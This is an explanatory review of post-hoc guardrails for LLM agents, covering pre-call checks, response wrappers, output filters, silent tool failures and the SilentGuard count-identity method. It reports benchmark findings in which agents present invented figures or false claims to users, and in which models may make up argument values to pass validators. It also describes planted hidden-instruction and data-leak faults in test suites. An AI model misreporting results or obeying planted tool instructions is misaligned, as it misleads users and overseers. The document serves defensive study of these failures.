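# What post-hoc guardrails can and cannot do for LLM agents: bad tool data, missing state, time, and replanning after tool failures

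## How an agent works and where a guardrail can sit

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task in a loop. It requests actions from outside software (its tools), reads the results and chooses the next step. Since an agent can spend money or send messages, developers add guardrails, which are automatic checks on what passes between the model, its tools and the user. A post-hoc guardrail checks what the model or a tool has already produced, without changing the model or its plan.

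### The agent loop

A tool is a function that a developer has described to the model. OpenAI's *Function calling* gives weather lookups and refunds for lost orders as examples. The model can only request a tool, which it does by producing a tool call, a short structured text with the tool's name and its arguments, such as an order number or a refund amount. Ordinary code around the model, called the harness, runs the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model.

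OpenAI's *Running agents* describes this cycle for the company's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents. The harness calls the model and inspects the output. If the output contains tool calls, the harness executes them and calls the model again. If the model hands the task to another, more specialised agent, the harness switches to that agent. The run ends when the model gives a final answer and requests no more tools. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a coding agent takes four turns: it runs a test suite and finds three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one and runs the tests again, then reports that they pass.

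Now take a shop's support agent with four tools. The tool get_order returns the record of an order, and check_stock returns the number of units in the warehouse. The other two act on the world: issue_refund sends money back to a customer, and send_email sends a message. A customer writes that the lamp in order 4417 arrived broken, and asks for a new one, or for a refund if the shop has none left. A successful run goes like this:

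1. The model calls get_order for order 4417. The result lists one desk lamp, product L-20, price €40, with a delivery date two days ago.
2. The model calls check_stock for L-20. The result is 0 units.
3. The model calls issue_refund for order 4417 and €40. The payment service returns a confirmation number.
4. The model calls send_email with a short message confirming the refund. The mail service accepts it.
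5. The model makes no further call and answers the customer: the lamp is out of stock, and €40 is on its way back.

This full sequence of calls, results and messages is the agent's trajectory. The refund in step 3 is right only if the zero in step 2 is correct, and no later step checks the zero.

### Four places for a check

A pre-call check can inspect the tool's name and arguments after the model produces the refund call and before the harness executes it. It can confirm that the tool exists and that the amount is a number under the shop's limit. This is the last chance to prevent the refund, and a check has more options here than anywhere else. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures, receive the agent's current plan along with the proposed call. They pass the call, block it, or return corrective feedback so that the agent can try again. If the agent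 uses up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call for good and alerts a person. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar component from IBM Research that sends a faulty call back to the model with reasons and a suggested correction. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) lists four possible verdicts, which are allow, deny, require approval, and transform, where the check rewrites the call.

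Blocking tool calls can also stop an agent from completing its task. Sigdel and Baral replayed recorded tool calls against simulated tools in 225 runs, under five sets of rules ranging from none to very strict. The strictest set blocked 68% of the planted unsafe actions, but task completion fell from 36% with no rules to 7%. The drop might be smaller for a real agent, because its model can correct a refused call and a replayed recording cannot.

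The next place a guardrail can sit is on the tool's response, before the model reads it. Code that intercepts one tool's responses is a response-level wrapper. Around check_stock, it would receive the "0 units" of step 2 and could let it through, attach a warning, replace it with an error message or have the harness repeat the call. Wright and colleagues put a language model here to read the user's query with the tool's response and judge whether the response accomplished the request fully, partly or not at all. They built it for services that return "200 OK", the web's code for success, with a text such as "Service under maintenance". A wrapper around issue_refund can only flag the confirmation or withhold it from the model, because the money has already been sent when the confirmation arrives.

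An output filter works on the final answer, which is step 5 in the shop's case. It can pass the text, remove a card number from it, replace it with a refusal or ask the model to write it again. By then the agent has already issued the refund and sent the email, and the filter does not receive the email because it isn't part of the final answer. A filter that receives only the answer also cannot determine whether a statement like "the lamp is out of stock" matches the warehouse's actual stock.

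A check across the whole trajectory reads more than these do, and developers can run it at different points. *DreamGuard* (2026) runs one before every step. Its model reads the history and the proposed action, estimates the risk, and returns pass, hold or block. It returns hold when the evidence is weak or when risk has built up over several steps. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) runs its check just before the final reply and judges the reply together with the calls and results behind it. In the shop, such a check could compare the promise of €40 with the payment service's confirmation. The paper calls this stage a "final defense line". The check can still stop a wrong reply at this stage, but a wrong refund would already have happened. After the run, a check can only help with repair. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how developers record and trace what agents do, lists debugging,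 audit and recovery as its uses.

All four places count as post-hoc, including a check that runs before a call, because the model has already produced the call. A filter on the customer's first message falls outside the definition, since the model has not produced anything yet, and so do extra training and a new planning method. A guardrail does no planning itself, though the model may well revise its plan after the guardrail rejects a call.

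A stateless check gives a verdict that depends only on the item it is checking. "No refund above €100" is a stateless rule because the same call gets the same verdict the first time and the fifth. A stateful monitor also uses a record of earlier calls, so it can enforce rules about several calls together. The enforcement procedure in Sigdel and Baral is stateful because it evaluates its rules against both the current call and a stored record of budgets and history. It then logs the decision, runs the tool if the rules allow it (and a person approves, where the rules require that), removes secrets from the output, and updates the record.

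*Guardrails*, from the makers of the agent framework LangChain, distinguishes checks that apply fixed rules, such as keyword lists and text patterns, from checks that ask a language model for a judgement. Rules are fast, cheap and predictable but can miss subtle violations. Models catch more of these but are slower and cost more.

### What current frameworks offer

Frameworks let developers run their own checks at set points in the loop, called hooks. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library calls these checks "rails", and its *Guardrail Types* page lists five kinds: input rails for the user's message, retrieval rails for documents fetched as background, dialog rails for the course of the conversation, execution rails for tool calls and their results, and output rails for the model's response. Input and output rails are the most common.

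NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* documents two rails for tool use in an experimental engine. When the model produces a call, one rail checks that the developer has declared the tool and that the arguments fit its JSON Schema, which specifies the fields a call needs and their types. A refund call with no order number would fail. When a result comes back, the other rail checks that it corresponds to an earlier call, names the same tool and has a permitted format. It does not compare the result with a declared response schema or check the content for safety. Neither rail keeps its own record between requests. The second can match results to calls because the application resends the conversation with each request.

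The same library offers a second way to add guardrails to agents, with larger gaps. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* runs input rails before every model call and output rails after every one, but the rails check only the main text field of a message. Tool call arguments are in a different field, so in NVIDIA's own example the rails miss a social security number in the body of an email call. Tool results also bypass the input rails. On the shop's run, this middleware would run before and after all five model calls without checking the refund amount or the stock figure. NVIDIA recommends output rails on the final response as mitigation, but adds that some of them wrongly flag the empty text of tool-calling messages. Developers can avoid this by switching output rails off, but they then lose the protection those rails provide.

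OpenAI's kit lets developers attach guardrails directly to a tool. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a tool guardrail runs before or after every use of the tool and can allow the step, reject it with a message, or raise an error that halts the run. If it rejects the step, the harness skips the call or replaces the output. Tool guardrails do not cover tools that OpenAI hosts or some built-in ones, including the tool for shell commands. Separate guardrails check the user's input and the final output. When several agents share a task, the output guardrail runs only for the agent that gives the final answer, and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. The same guide describes a pause for human approval, using the example of a support agent with a cancel_order tool. The run stops before the cancellation, saves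 its state, and resumes once someone has approved or rejected the call. The shop could treat issue_refund the same way.

A guardrail can itself fail, and the frameworks handle this differently. NVIDIA's tool rails block the request if they hit an error. According to Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Agent SDK, if a pre-call check crashes, the call continues to the normal permission rules unless the developer has chosen to block it. If the check times out, the call is blocked. A configuration mistake can also disable a guardrail. With one way of loading NVIDIA's library, a misspelled rail name in the settings file turns off the tool rails with only a warning in the log.

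### Two distinctions between tool failures

Something can go wrong in step 1 or 2. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classifies such failures by two criteria for ToolMaze, a benchmark that plants faults in an agent's tools. One is whether the failure comes with an error signal. An explicit failure produces an error code or a timeout. A silent failure ("implicit" in the paper) is a well-formed response, marked as successful, whose content is wrong or does not answer the request. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) makes the same distinction in an experiment with four planted faults. Three are loud: a timeout, a missing tool, and a call rejected as if someone had renamed a parameter. In the quiet one, the tool returns a value of the right type and shape but with altered content, such as a number changed by 20 to 60%.

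The other line is how long the fault lasts. Transient faults clear on a retry. Permanent faults do not, and the agent has to find another tool or stop and say that it could not finish. Here is one example of each combination for the shop's agent:

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | check_stock returns error 503, "Service Temporarily Unavailable"; the next call works | check_stock returns error 410 on every call, because the shop has retired the tool |
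| Silent | check_stock returns −3 units while an inventory update is late; the next call returns the true count | get_order returns another customer's order, correctly formatted, on every call |

Zhu and colleagues use the negative stock count as an example of a silent failure. Their list of error codes shows why explicit failures are easier to handle. Codes for transient faults (503, or 429 for too many requests) suggest waiting, and codes for permanent ones (404, 410) suggest giving up on the tool. A silent failure comes with no code to show which kind of fault it is. An agent that doubts a stock count can request it again to see whether the fault persists, but it cannot safely repeat a refund request.

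Anyone who builds the shop's agent therefore has to work out which of these failures a check can detect from each place, and whether it can do so before the money is transferred.

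## What checks on a single call or response catch

A check on a single tool call or response can catch many failures, such as a refund request without an order number, a stock count of minus three, or an error message inside a response marked as successful. The simplest checks use ordinary code and are very accurate at what they test.

### Checking a call before it runs

If the shop's model requests a refund of "forty euros", ordinary code can reject the call because the schema of issue_refund requires a number. In *Gecko*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a checker of this kind for a simulator in which agents rehearse their tool calls. The code checks the tool's name, the required arguments and their types. It also checks for unknown arguments and compares each value with any range, format or list of permitted values in the schema. On simple tasks from a public tool-calling benchmark,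 the code caught every schema violation, and the checker as a whole rejected no correct call.

A value can fit the schema and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a stock-price tool whose description asks for a ticker symbol. "Apple Inc." passes the schema check because it is text, but the tool needs "AAPL". Gecko uses a helper model to look for such errors. In their tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen 2.5 7B caught 63% to 71% of them, and a current model would probably catch more.

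IBM's Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK), a set of ten components for different points in the agent loop, combines both methods in its pre-call check, SPARC. As Wright and colleagues describe it, fixed rules first check the call against the schema. One or more language models then judge whether the tool suits the request, whether the argument values come from the conversation, and whether the agent has skipped a prerequisite. SPARC can also convert dates, currencies and units into the form a tool expects. In an example from the component's documentation, ALTK's *SPARC*, the user wants to email team@company.com, but the model addresses the message to teams@company.com. Both addresses are valid, so the mistake can be found only by comparing the call with the conversation.

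IBM tested SPARC on 1,500 requests, each paired with a correct and an incorrect call. Its faster model-based setting gave the right verdict 88.1% of the time and took 2.5 seconds per call, which would add about ten seconds to the shop's four calls. The effect on whole tasks was small. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, GPT-4o succeeded 47% of the time without SPARC and 48.5% with it. The chance of solving the same task in all four attempts rose from 26% to 30%. ALTK's list of components gives this four-point gain as a 15% improvement, which is relative to the original 26%.

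### Checking and reshaping a response

Developers can also write a schema for a tool's results. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to tools. *Tools* (2026), part of its specification, requires servers to return results that fit the declared schema and recommends that the agent's side check them. If the schema for check_stock requires a whole number of at least zero, a wrapper will reject a count of −3, or the text "Service under maintenance" in a response marked as successful. A schema can therefore catch some silent failures, but it would accept a false count of 0 because that value fits the schema.

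Schemas help less when a tool returns free text, or a table that may not contain what the user wanted. For these cases, ALTK has Silent Error Review, the model-based response check described earlier. IBM tested it with an agent that answers questions from databases. According to ALTK's *Silent Review*, the share of questions answered at least partly rose from 6.1% to 10.4%, and the average number of steps fell from 8.5 to 7.9. The relative gain is large, but the agent still failed on nearly nine questions in ten, so it is hard to infer how much the check would help an agent that usually succeeds.

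Other components change the format of the data without checking whether it is correct. Tools often return long, deeply nested records in JSON, a standard format for structured data, and models make mistakes when they read them. ALTK's JSON Processor has a model write a short Python function that extracts the required value from the record. The component runs the function and passes only its result to the agent. If get_order returned a customer's entire purchase history, the function could return only the price of the lamp. Wright and colleagues report a 16% average improvement over having the model read the record directly, across 15 models and about 1,300 queries. If the price in the record is wrong, the function still extracts the wrong price.

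### Telling the agent what went wrong

A model can correct a rejected call only if it receives the reason for the rejection. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*, a change to the Model Context Protocol standard, describes a failure in the coding tool Cursor, which typically sent a flight-booking tool dates in 2024 that had already passed. Cursor repeated the same request three times because the model never received the error message. The dates had the right format, and JSON Schema cannot express "in the future", so the flight tool had to check this itself. Under the current specification, a tool returns such a failure as a result marked as an error, with a message that includes today's date and the rule that the departure date must be in the future. The agent's side should then pass the message to the model.

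*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested how well this loop works with nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models produced JSON for a three-step question-answering program rather than tool calls, but the JSON had to satisfy the same sort of schema. Ordinary code validated each output and sent any error back to the model, which had up to three more tries at each step. The share of attempts that failed ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Even so, 948 of the 973 runs finished.

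Haiku accounted for 24 of the 25 unfinished runs, partly because of the error messages it received. On every first attempt, Haiku wrapped its JSON in Markdown code fences. The validator couldn't parse this and reported only a parsing error. In the failed runs, one of the text fields was also too long from the start, but the validator couldn't report that until Haiku removed the fences. Few attempts remained by then, and in 23 of the 24 runs Haiku received the length error only once before its last attempt. Verma recommends removing the fences before validating the JSON and basing the error message on the result, but the study did not test whether this helps.

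A system can also repair a call without returning it to the agent. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a "schema gate" for small models that rejects an invalid call and attempts repairs within a fixed limit. The gate checks each repaired call again before it runs. Handling repairs this way keeps failed calls and their error messages from cluttering the text the agent reads.

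An output that passes validation on a later try can still be false. Verma measured only whether outputs fitted the schema, and a model could respond to a "missing order number" error by making one up. SPARC guards against this by looking for values that do not come from the conversation, but this check also relies on a model's judgement.

### How many agent failures these checks prevent

The results in *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) give an idea of how much such checks help complete agents. The benchmark has 580 scenarios and 81 simulated tools, covering six areas such as customer service, email and calendars. The tools work normally in 398 scenarios. In the other 182, a tool returns something awkward, such as an error, incomplete data, several matches where the agent expected one, far too much text, or a hidden instruction. Seven of the eight authors work for Vectara,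 a vendor whose agent platform is one of the three frameworks tested, along with LangChain and LlamaIndex.

An agent passed a scenario only if both its calls and its final answer were correct. The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max and GPT-OSS-120B, all released in 2025. The best average without guardrails was 74.8%, for Opus 4.5 on Vectara's platform. The choice of framework changed each model's average by less than four points.

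Naik and colleagues then added three guardrails to LlamaIndex. One validates the arguments of a proposed call, one checks for required tools that the agent has skipped, and one checks for redundant or irrelevant calls. They call the guardrails "rule-based", but all three run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reads the conversation, the list of tools and the proposed call. The results therefore measure a model's judgement more than fixed rules.

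All six models improved with the guardrails, by 2.8 points (GPT-5.2 Pro) to 7.7 points (DeepSeek-V3.2). Adding safety instructions to the prompt helped every model less, with effects ranging from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 5.5. For Opus 4.5, the guardrails turned 30 of its 151 failures into successes (a recovery rate of 19.9%) and 2 of its 429 successes into failures (a false positive rate of 0.5%). That is a worthwhile gain, though four fifths of the failures remained. The figures may overstate the benefit because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and graded the results, so the guardrails and the grader may share the same mistakes. The grader agreed with human annotators in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

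The most common failure for every model was a required call that the agent never made, which helps explain why so many failures remained. Missing calls accounted for 52% to 57% of failures for GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, 46% to 48% for Opus 4.5, and 36% to 40% for the other two models. The paper associates this failure with stronger models, though GPT-OSS-120B was among the weakest tested. Invalid or missing arguments, which schema checks are designed to catch, accounted for only 5% to 17% of failures.

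In the shop, the agent might refund the €40 without calling check_stock. A wrapper around check_stock would not run, because there is no response for it to inspect. A schema check on the refund would pass, since the order number and amount are valid. The guardrail for skipped tools can catch the omission because it checks the conversation for a stock lookup when the agent proposes the refund. But it runs only when the agent proposes a call, so it would not catch a missing email if the agent issued the refund and then gave its final answer without sending one.

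### Which tool faults a wrapper can fix

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) studies failures that begin in the tools. The software runs an agent once with working tools and records every tool response, then repeats the run with one response altered. A developer can add a mitigation, such as an automatic retry, and rerun the agent with the same fault to see whether the failure disappears.

The 120 scenarios cover twelve types of fault, with ten scenarios each. Four types concern tool execution: a timeout, a server error, denied permission, and a renamed or missing field. Four concern data quality: outdated data, two tools that contradict each other, an answer to a different question, and an empty result with no error. The four security faults are a hidden instruction in a response, a hidden instruction in a tool's description, a fabricated fact, and an instruction to send the user's data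 to an attacker. To pass, an agent generally has to report the fault or ignore the planted content, and must not present bad data as reliable.

Mazumder and Lia tested five agents built on four models. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed the most scenarios, 105, and Llama 3.3 70B the fewest, 77. Data quality was the weakest category for every agent. On average, the agents passed 4 to 5 of the 10 scenarios for each data-quality fault, compared with 8 or more for nearly all the other faults.

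The mitigation experiment used only the Llama agent. It had already passed all ten scenarios for each of four faults, namely a changed field, both kinds of hidden instruction, and the fabricated fact. The table gives its passes out of ten for each of the other eight faults.

| Fault | No mitigation | Retry | Schema-aware handling | Injection filter | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
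| Server error | 5 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Permission refused | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Outdated data | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Contradictory data | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Empty result, no error | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Instruction to leak data | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Retrying solved all three execution faults in the table. In one scenario, a tool that validates a scheduling command timed out, but the agent still told the user that the command was valid. With the mitigation, the wrapper repeated the call and the agent correctly reported the tool's result. But AgentCheck alters only one response, so the fault is gone when the wrapper tries again. That is realistic for a timeout, but a real permission refusal would usually persist when the call is retried.

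The three data faults whose scores hardly changed have nothing in their form to trigger a wrapper. Mazumder and Lia suggest that catching them requires checking timestamps, comparing calls, and checking relevance. An empty result is easier to catch because code can detect a list with no entries, and the combined mitigations raised its score from 1 to 7. The score for the instruction to leak data stayed at 7 because no mitigation targeted it.

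Small differences in the table may be noise. Without any mitigation, the same Llama agent passed 8 of the server-error scenarios in the earlier comparison of agents and 5 here. On timeouts, combining the mitigations did worse than retrying alone, so their benefits don't simply add up.

### Retrying an answer or rewriting it

When a check rejects an answer, the system can ask for another attempt or try to repair the text. *Bridging the Safety Gap* (Han, Avestimehr and He, 2025) used ordinary code for simple cases and a model for harder ones. The code handled malicious links with 100% accuracy in about a second per query. For made-up statements, a detector produced an explanation of the problem and a second model used it to correct the answer, with 80.7% accuracy.

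Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, compared retrying with rewriting, using a system that they built at their company, Responsible AI Labs. RAIL Guard scores a text from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, reliability, privacy and transparency. Four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) produced 4,276 answers, of which 426 had an overall score below the pass mark of 7. Each of these went through three procedures, with up to three tries in each:

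| Procedure | Convergence | Usefulness afterwards (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer and ask again, without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Return the scores and comments to the same model | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| Have a separate, safety-tuned model rewrite the answer | 96.9% | 3.65 |

"Convergence" is the share of the 426 failing answers that reached a score of 7 within those tries. RAIL Guard assigned the score, so convergence does not measure whether an answer was true. The rewriting model also received the evaluator's comments and was told to satisfy all eight qualities, which makes a high score from the same evaluator less surprising. The scores were not checked against human experts' judgments. The rewrites were also less useful to the user, as rated by GPT-5.2, with the usefulness score falling 22.3%, from 4.70 to 3.65.

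The benefit of feedback depends on which qualities are counted. Three of the eight (transparency, accountability and inclusivity) failed in more than 80% of all answers, and repairs rarely fixed these failures. On the other five, asking again succeeded for 79.8% of the answers without feedback and 86.6% with it. Much of the improvement on these five came from generating another answer.

A separate experiment applied RAIL Guard to tool calls, with 400 scenarios and the same four models. Without a guardrail, agents executed an unsafe call in 10.6% of runs. A pre-call check lowered this to 7.7%, and also letting the agent revise its plan after a rejection lowered it to 7.1%, without a measurable loss in completed tasks. The further drop from revision was small enough to be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the fewest unsafe calls, in 2.4% of runs, when RAIL Guard checked only its text, because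 it tended not to make a call that it had refused in words. GPT-5.3 improved only from 16.8% to 14.0% with both the pre-call check and plan revision.

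## Tool results that look valid but are wrong

The shop's agent refunded the broken lamp because check_stock returned 0 units. Suppose the agent searched for product "L-20", but the warehouse system lists it as "L20". If the system finds no match, it may return 0 with a success status. The response has the right fields and a plausible number, so it passes the schema checks described above. The customer then gets a refund even though a replacement is on the shelf.

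Search filters are a common source of silent failures. A filter is a condition that narrows a query, such as "only samples that passed quality control". Software can misread or ignore a filter without reporting an error.

### How a filter goes missing

Many tools give an agent access to an API, the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent four requests to a commercial API for finding people by job and employer. All four asked for vice presidents, and three also asked for companies with 51 to 200 employees. The API's own terms for these are "vp" and "51,200". Every response had status 200, the code for success, and no error message.

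| Job level sent | Company size sent | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | none | 160,884 |

The last two counts are identical, so the API discarded the hyphenated range and searched companies of every size. An agent that wrote the range this way would overstate the answer more than fivefold. The search for "vice_president" understated the answer, because the term is outside the API's vocabulary and matched nobody.

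Some APIs ignore filters by design. HL7, the organisation behind the FHIR standard for health data, says servers should generally ignore search parameters they do not recognise. One reason is that software between the client and the server may add parameters. A client can request an error instead, but the server does not have to comply. However, servers must return the parameters they actually used, and HL7 requires applications to check these where necessary. If a server returns them, a response-level wrapper can compare the filters sent with the filters applied and spot a missing one.

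### How common silent failures are

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs. Each received an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered query, and two or three queries with a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten of the APIs responded to at least one wrong name with status 200 and the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, a count 691 times too large. The other nine returned counts about 2 to 83 times too large, and a doubled count is much harder to notice than one in the millions. The remaining five rejected the unknown name with an error.

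A misspelled value can have the same effect as a misspelled name. Three APIs ignored a filter when its value contained a typo, such as a bad date. Six of the 14 that the team could test for page size returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. Of the 15 APIs, 11 had at least one of these faults. These figures show how many APIs can fail this way, not how often agents trigger the failures in ordinary use.

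Li and colleagues looked for what predicts a silent failure. They altered valid requests in 219 ways across 27 vendors, for example by replacing a term with a synonym, and excluded cases where the API understood the altered request anyway. All 111 altered requests produced an error when the schema defined the permitted values in a form that code can check, but 44 of 61 failed silently when only the written description mentioned the constraint.

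The schema validator of Monid produced all but one of those 111 errors. Monid is the intermediary through which the team reached the vendors, and the authors are affiliated with it. The result therefore shows more about what a pre-call check can enforce than about how vendors behave. Such a check can often enforce little, because only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters in public API specifications declared any constraint that code could test.

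### What agents do with an empty result

Li and colleagues then gave 12 models ordinary requests, such as finding engineers at US companies. The API's department filter accepted 18 terms, but its description gave only one, "executive", as an example. The models chose an unaccepted term in all 88 attempts, and the API returned no rows. The team had picked this filter because its documentation was incomplete, so the rate is not typical. On two other vendors' APIs, 355 calls produced no empty results of this kind. One of those APIs also left its accepted values undocumented, but they were standard language codes that every model knew.

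In the full agent loop, where a model could read the result and call the tool again, 94 runs ended on an empty result. The model had retried with a different value in only 11 of these runs, and none of the 11 recovered any records. One model searched for "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity". The accepted term was "it", which trying synonyms is unlikely to find. Another model dropped the filter during its attempts and received 42.6 million rows.

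Most of the final answers included some caution, but in 41% the agent told the user that no such people exist, and in 12% it gave an invented figure. One answer read, "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." When Li and colleagues listed the accepted terms in the schema, failures on this filter fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. This is an easy fix for a developer who already knows the accepted terms, but they had to find them by trying one term after another.

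### Why the response alone cannot reveal the fault

For example, a catalogue might contain 400 biological samples, including 150 tumour samples, 60 of which passed quality control. An agent queries the API for the number of tumour samples that passed quality control, but the API ignores the quality filter and returns 150.

In a second catalogue, 150 tumour samples really did pass quality control and the API works correctly. The agent sends the same request and receives exactly the same response. A check that reads only the request and the response has identical input in both cases, so it must accept both responses or reject both. Using a better model or a longer checklist doesn't change this.

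Detecting the fault requires more information, such as an independent source, a list of the filters the server applied, or the results of other queries. The problem is smaller when the tool returns full records, because code can check whether each record meets the filter, although this cannot detect records the API left out.

### The count identity

Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, a set of checks in the harness that sends extra queries to the same API. Let A stand for "tumour sample", B for "passed quality control", and N for the count that the API returns. Every tumour sample either passed or did not, and none did both, so a correct API must satisfy

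N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

The counts for "A and B" and "A and not B" should add up to the count for A. With the true counts, 60 + 90 = 150. If the API ignores the last filter, it returns 150 for both queries, and their sum is 300 instead of the 150 it returns for A alone. The harness can therefore detect that something is wrong without having the true count.

Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su used the same idea to test database software. They split a query into parts and compared the combined results of the parts with the result of the whole query. This exposed 175 bugs in systems such as MySQL and SQLite, according to Never Work in Theory's *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2021). SilentGuard applies the idea to an agent's queries while the agent is working.

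A single test can miss a fault in the other filter. Suppose that 100 of the 400 samples passed quality control, and that the API ignores A instead of B. It returns 100 for "A and B", 300 for "A and not B", and 400 for A alone. The identity holds, since 100 + 300 = 400, even though the correct count for "A and B" is 60. Swapping A and B exposes the fault, because the API returns 100 for each of "B and A", "B and not A", and B alone, so the identity fails. SilentGuard therefore tests every condition in turn, which takes four extra queries for two conditions and six for three.

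The next table shows other faults in the same catalogue. For the prefix fault, assume that B means a status of exactly "pass" and that another 15 tumour samples have the status "pass-provisional".

| What the API does | N(A and B) | N(A and not B) | N(A) | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 60 | 90 | 150 | Holds |
| Ignores B | 150 | 150 | 150 | Broken |
| Joins the conditions with "or" | 190 | 360 | 150 | Broken |
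| Never returns a count above 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Broken |
| Adds 1 to every count | 61 | 91 | 151 | Broken |
| Matches only the start of a value | 75 | 75 | 150 | Holds |
| Finds no match for the agent's term for B | 0 | 150 | 150 | Holds |

The last two rows give wrong answers that the identity cannot detect. With prefix matching, the API moves 15 samples from one count to the other, so the sum stays the same. In the final row, the API searches for the agent's term exactly as written. Dip and colleagues classify this as correct behaviour, but Li and colleagues count it as a silent failure. The "vice_president" query would probably have passed the count identity check, and the shop's search for "L-20" would pass it too.

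The identity also cannot test a filter that the agent never sends. In the car listings that Li and colleagues studied, the documentation described a vehicle's condition as "used or new", although the API also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested "used" in all 23 attempts and received 21 plausible listings. The API answered their request correctly, but that request was less specific than the user's.

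This kind of error was frequent on real APIs. Dip and colleagues replayed the queries behind 60 wrong answers and found that the count identity would have caught only 8. In 14 cases the agent had dropped a condition, and in 38 it had written a different but internally consistent query.

A correct count can also fail the test. If 10 tumour samples have no recorded quality status, many databases count them under neither "passed" nor "not passed", so the sum is 60 + 80 = 140 instead of 150. Rigger and Su's method has a third part for such missing values, but SilentGuard does not. Estimated totals, or totals that change between queries, can also break the identity. The identity held on all 25 live queries the team tried, but that is a small sample.

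### From a failed check to a withheld answer

SilentGuard acts at several points in the agent loop:

1. Before a call runs, the harness compares its parameters with the API's published list. It rejects an unknown parameter and tells the agent which ones exist.
2. When a count comes back, the harness runs the extra queries. If the identity fails, it repeats the original call once, in case the fault was temporary.
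3. If the repeated call fails too, the harness removes the count from the response and adds a note that it could not verify the value.
4. When the agent gives its final answer, the harness accepts only a count from a query that passed. The query must also have at least as many conditions as any other in the run, so that a verified count for a looser question cannot stand in for the real answer.
5. After two rejected answers, the harness answers that the count cannot be determined.

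SilentGuard thus combines a pre-call check, a response-level wrapper and an output filter. It is also a stateful monitor, because step 4 needs a record of earlier queries. None of this requires an extra model call.

For tools with no exact identity to test, SilentGuard learns rules such as "the price is positive" from earlier correct responses. This method comes from *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026), which attaches non-binding warnings to results that break such rules. SilentGuard also only warns when a result breaks a learned rule, because the rule itself can be wrong.

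Dip and colleagues built the benchmark AgentOrchBench to compare ways of handling a false count. Each of its 36 counting tasks asks how many of 400 synthetic records meet two or three conditions. The catalogue returns only a total, so the agent cannot inspect the records. The team planted six types of silent fault, which persist however often the agent repeats a query. Seven open models attempted every task twice under each fault and twice without one. The models were Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.3 70B, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and gpt-oss-120b.

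In one group of set-ups, gpt-oss-120b judged each result. It received either the request and response alone or those plus evidence, which was the counts from the harness's extra queries. The harness either passed the verdict to the agent as advice or enforced it by blocking the result. The table shows the percentage of runs, averaged over the seven models.

| Set-up | Wrong, with fault | Correct, with fault | No count given, with fault | Correct, no fault |
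|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 84.9 |
| Judge without evidence, advice | 71.7 | 16.3 | 11.9 | 80.7 |
| Judge without evidence, blocking | 70.8 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 83.7 |
| Judge with evidence, advice | 71.2 | 17.4 | 11.4 | 86.5 |
| Warning from the count check | 70.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 86.3 |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2 | 5.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 |
| Judge with evidence, blocking | 6.1 | 3.5 | 90.4 | 81.7 |
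| SilentGuard withholds the count | 1.7 | 2.4 | 95.8 | 84.9 |

Blocking barely helped when the judge had no evidence, as the argument about the two catalogues predicts. Other methods that rely on the response alone did no better. A checklist in the prompt left 72.3% of answers wrong, and a second model that reviewed each call before it ran left 73.8% wrong. Sending every call twice left 74.4% wrong because the faults persisted, and doing this with a payment tool could also repeat the payment.

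The 1.7% was measured under conditions that favoured the guard, since the same team designed the guard and the benchmark, and chose six faults that the count identity can usually detect. The comparison between the rows is more informative because the models, tasks and faults are the same in each.

### Agents that notice a fault and answer anyway

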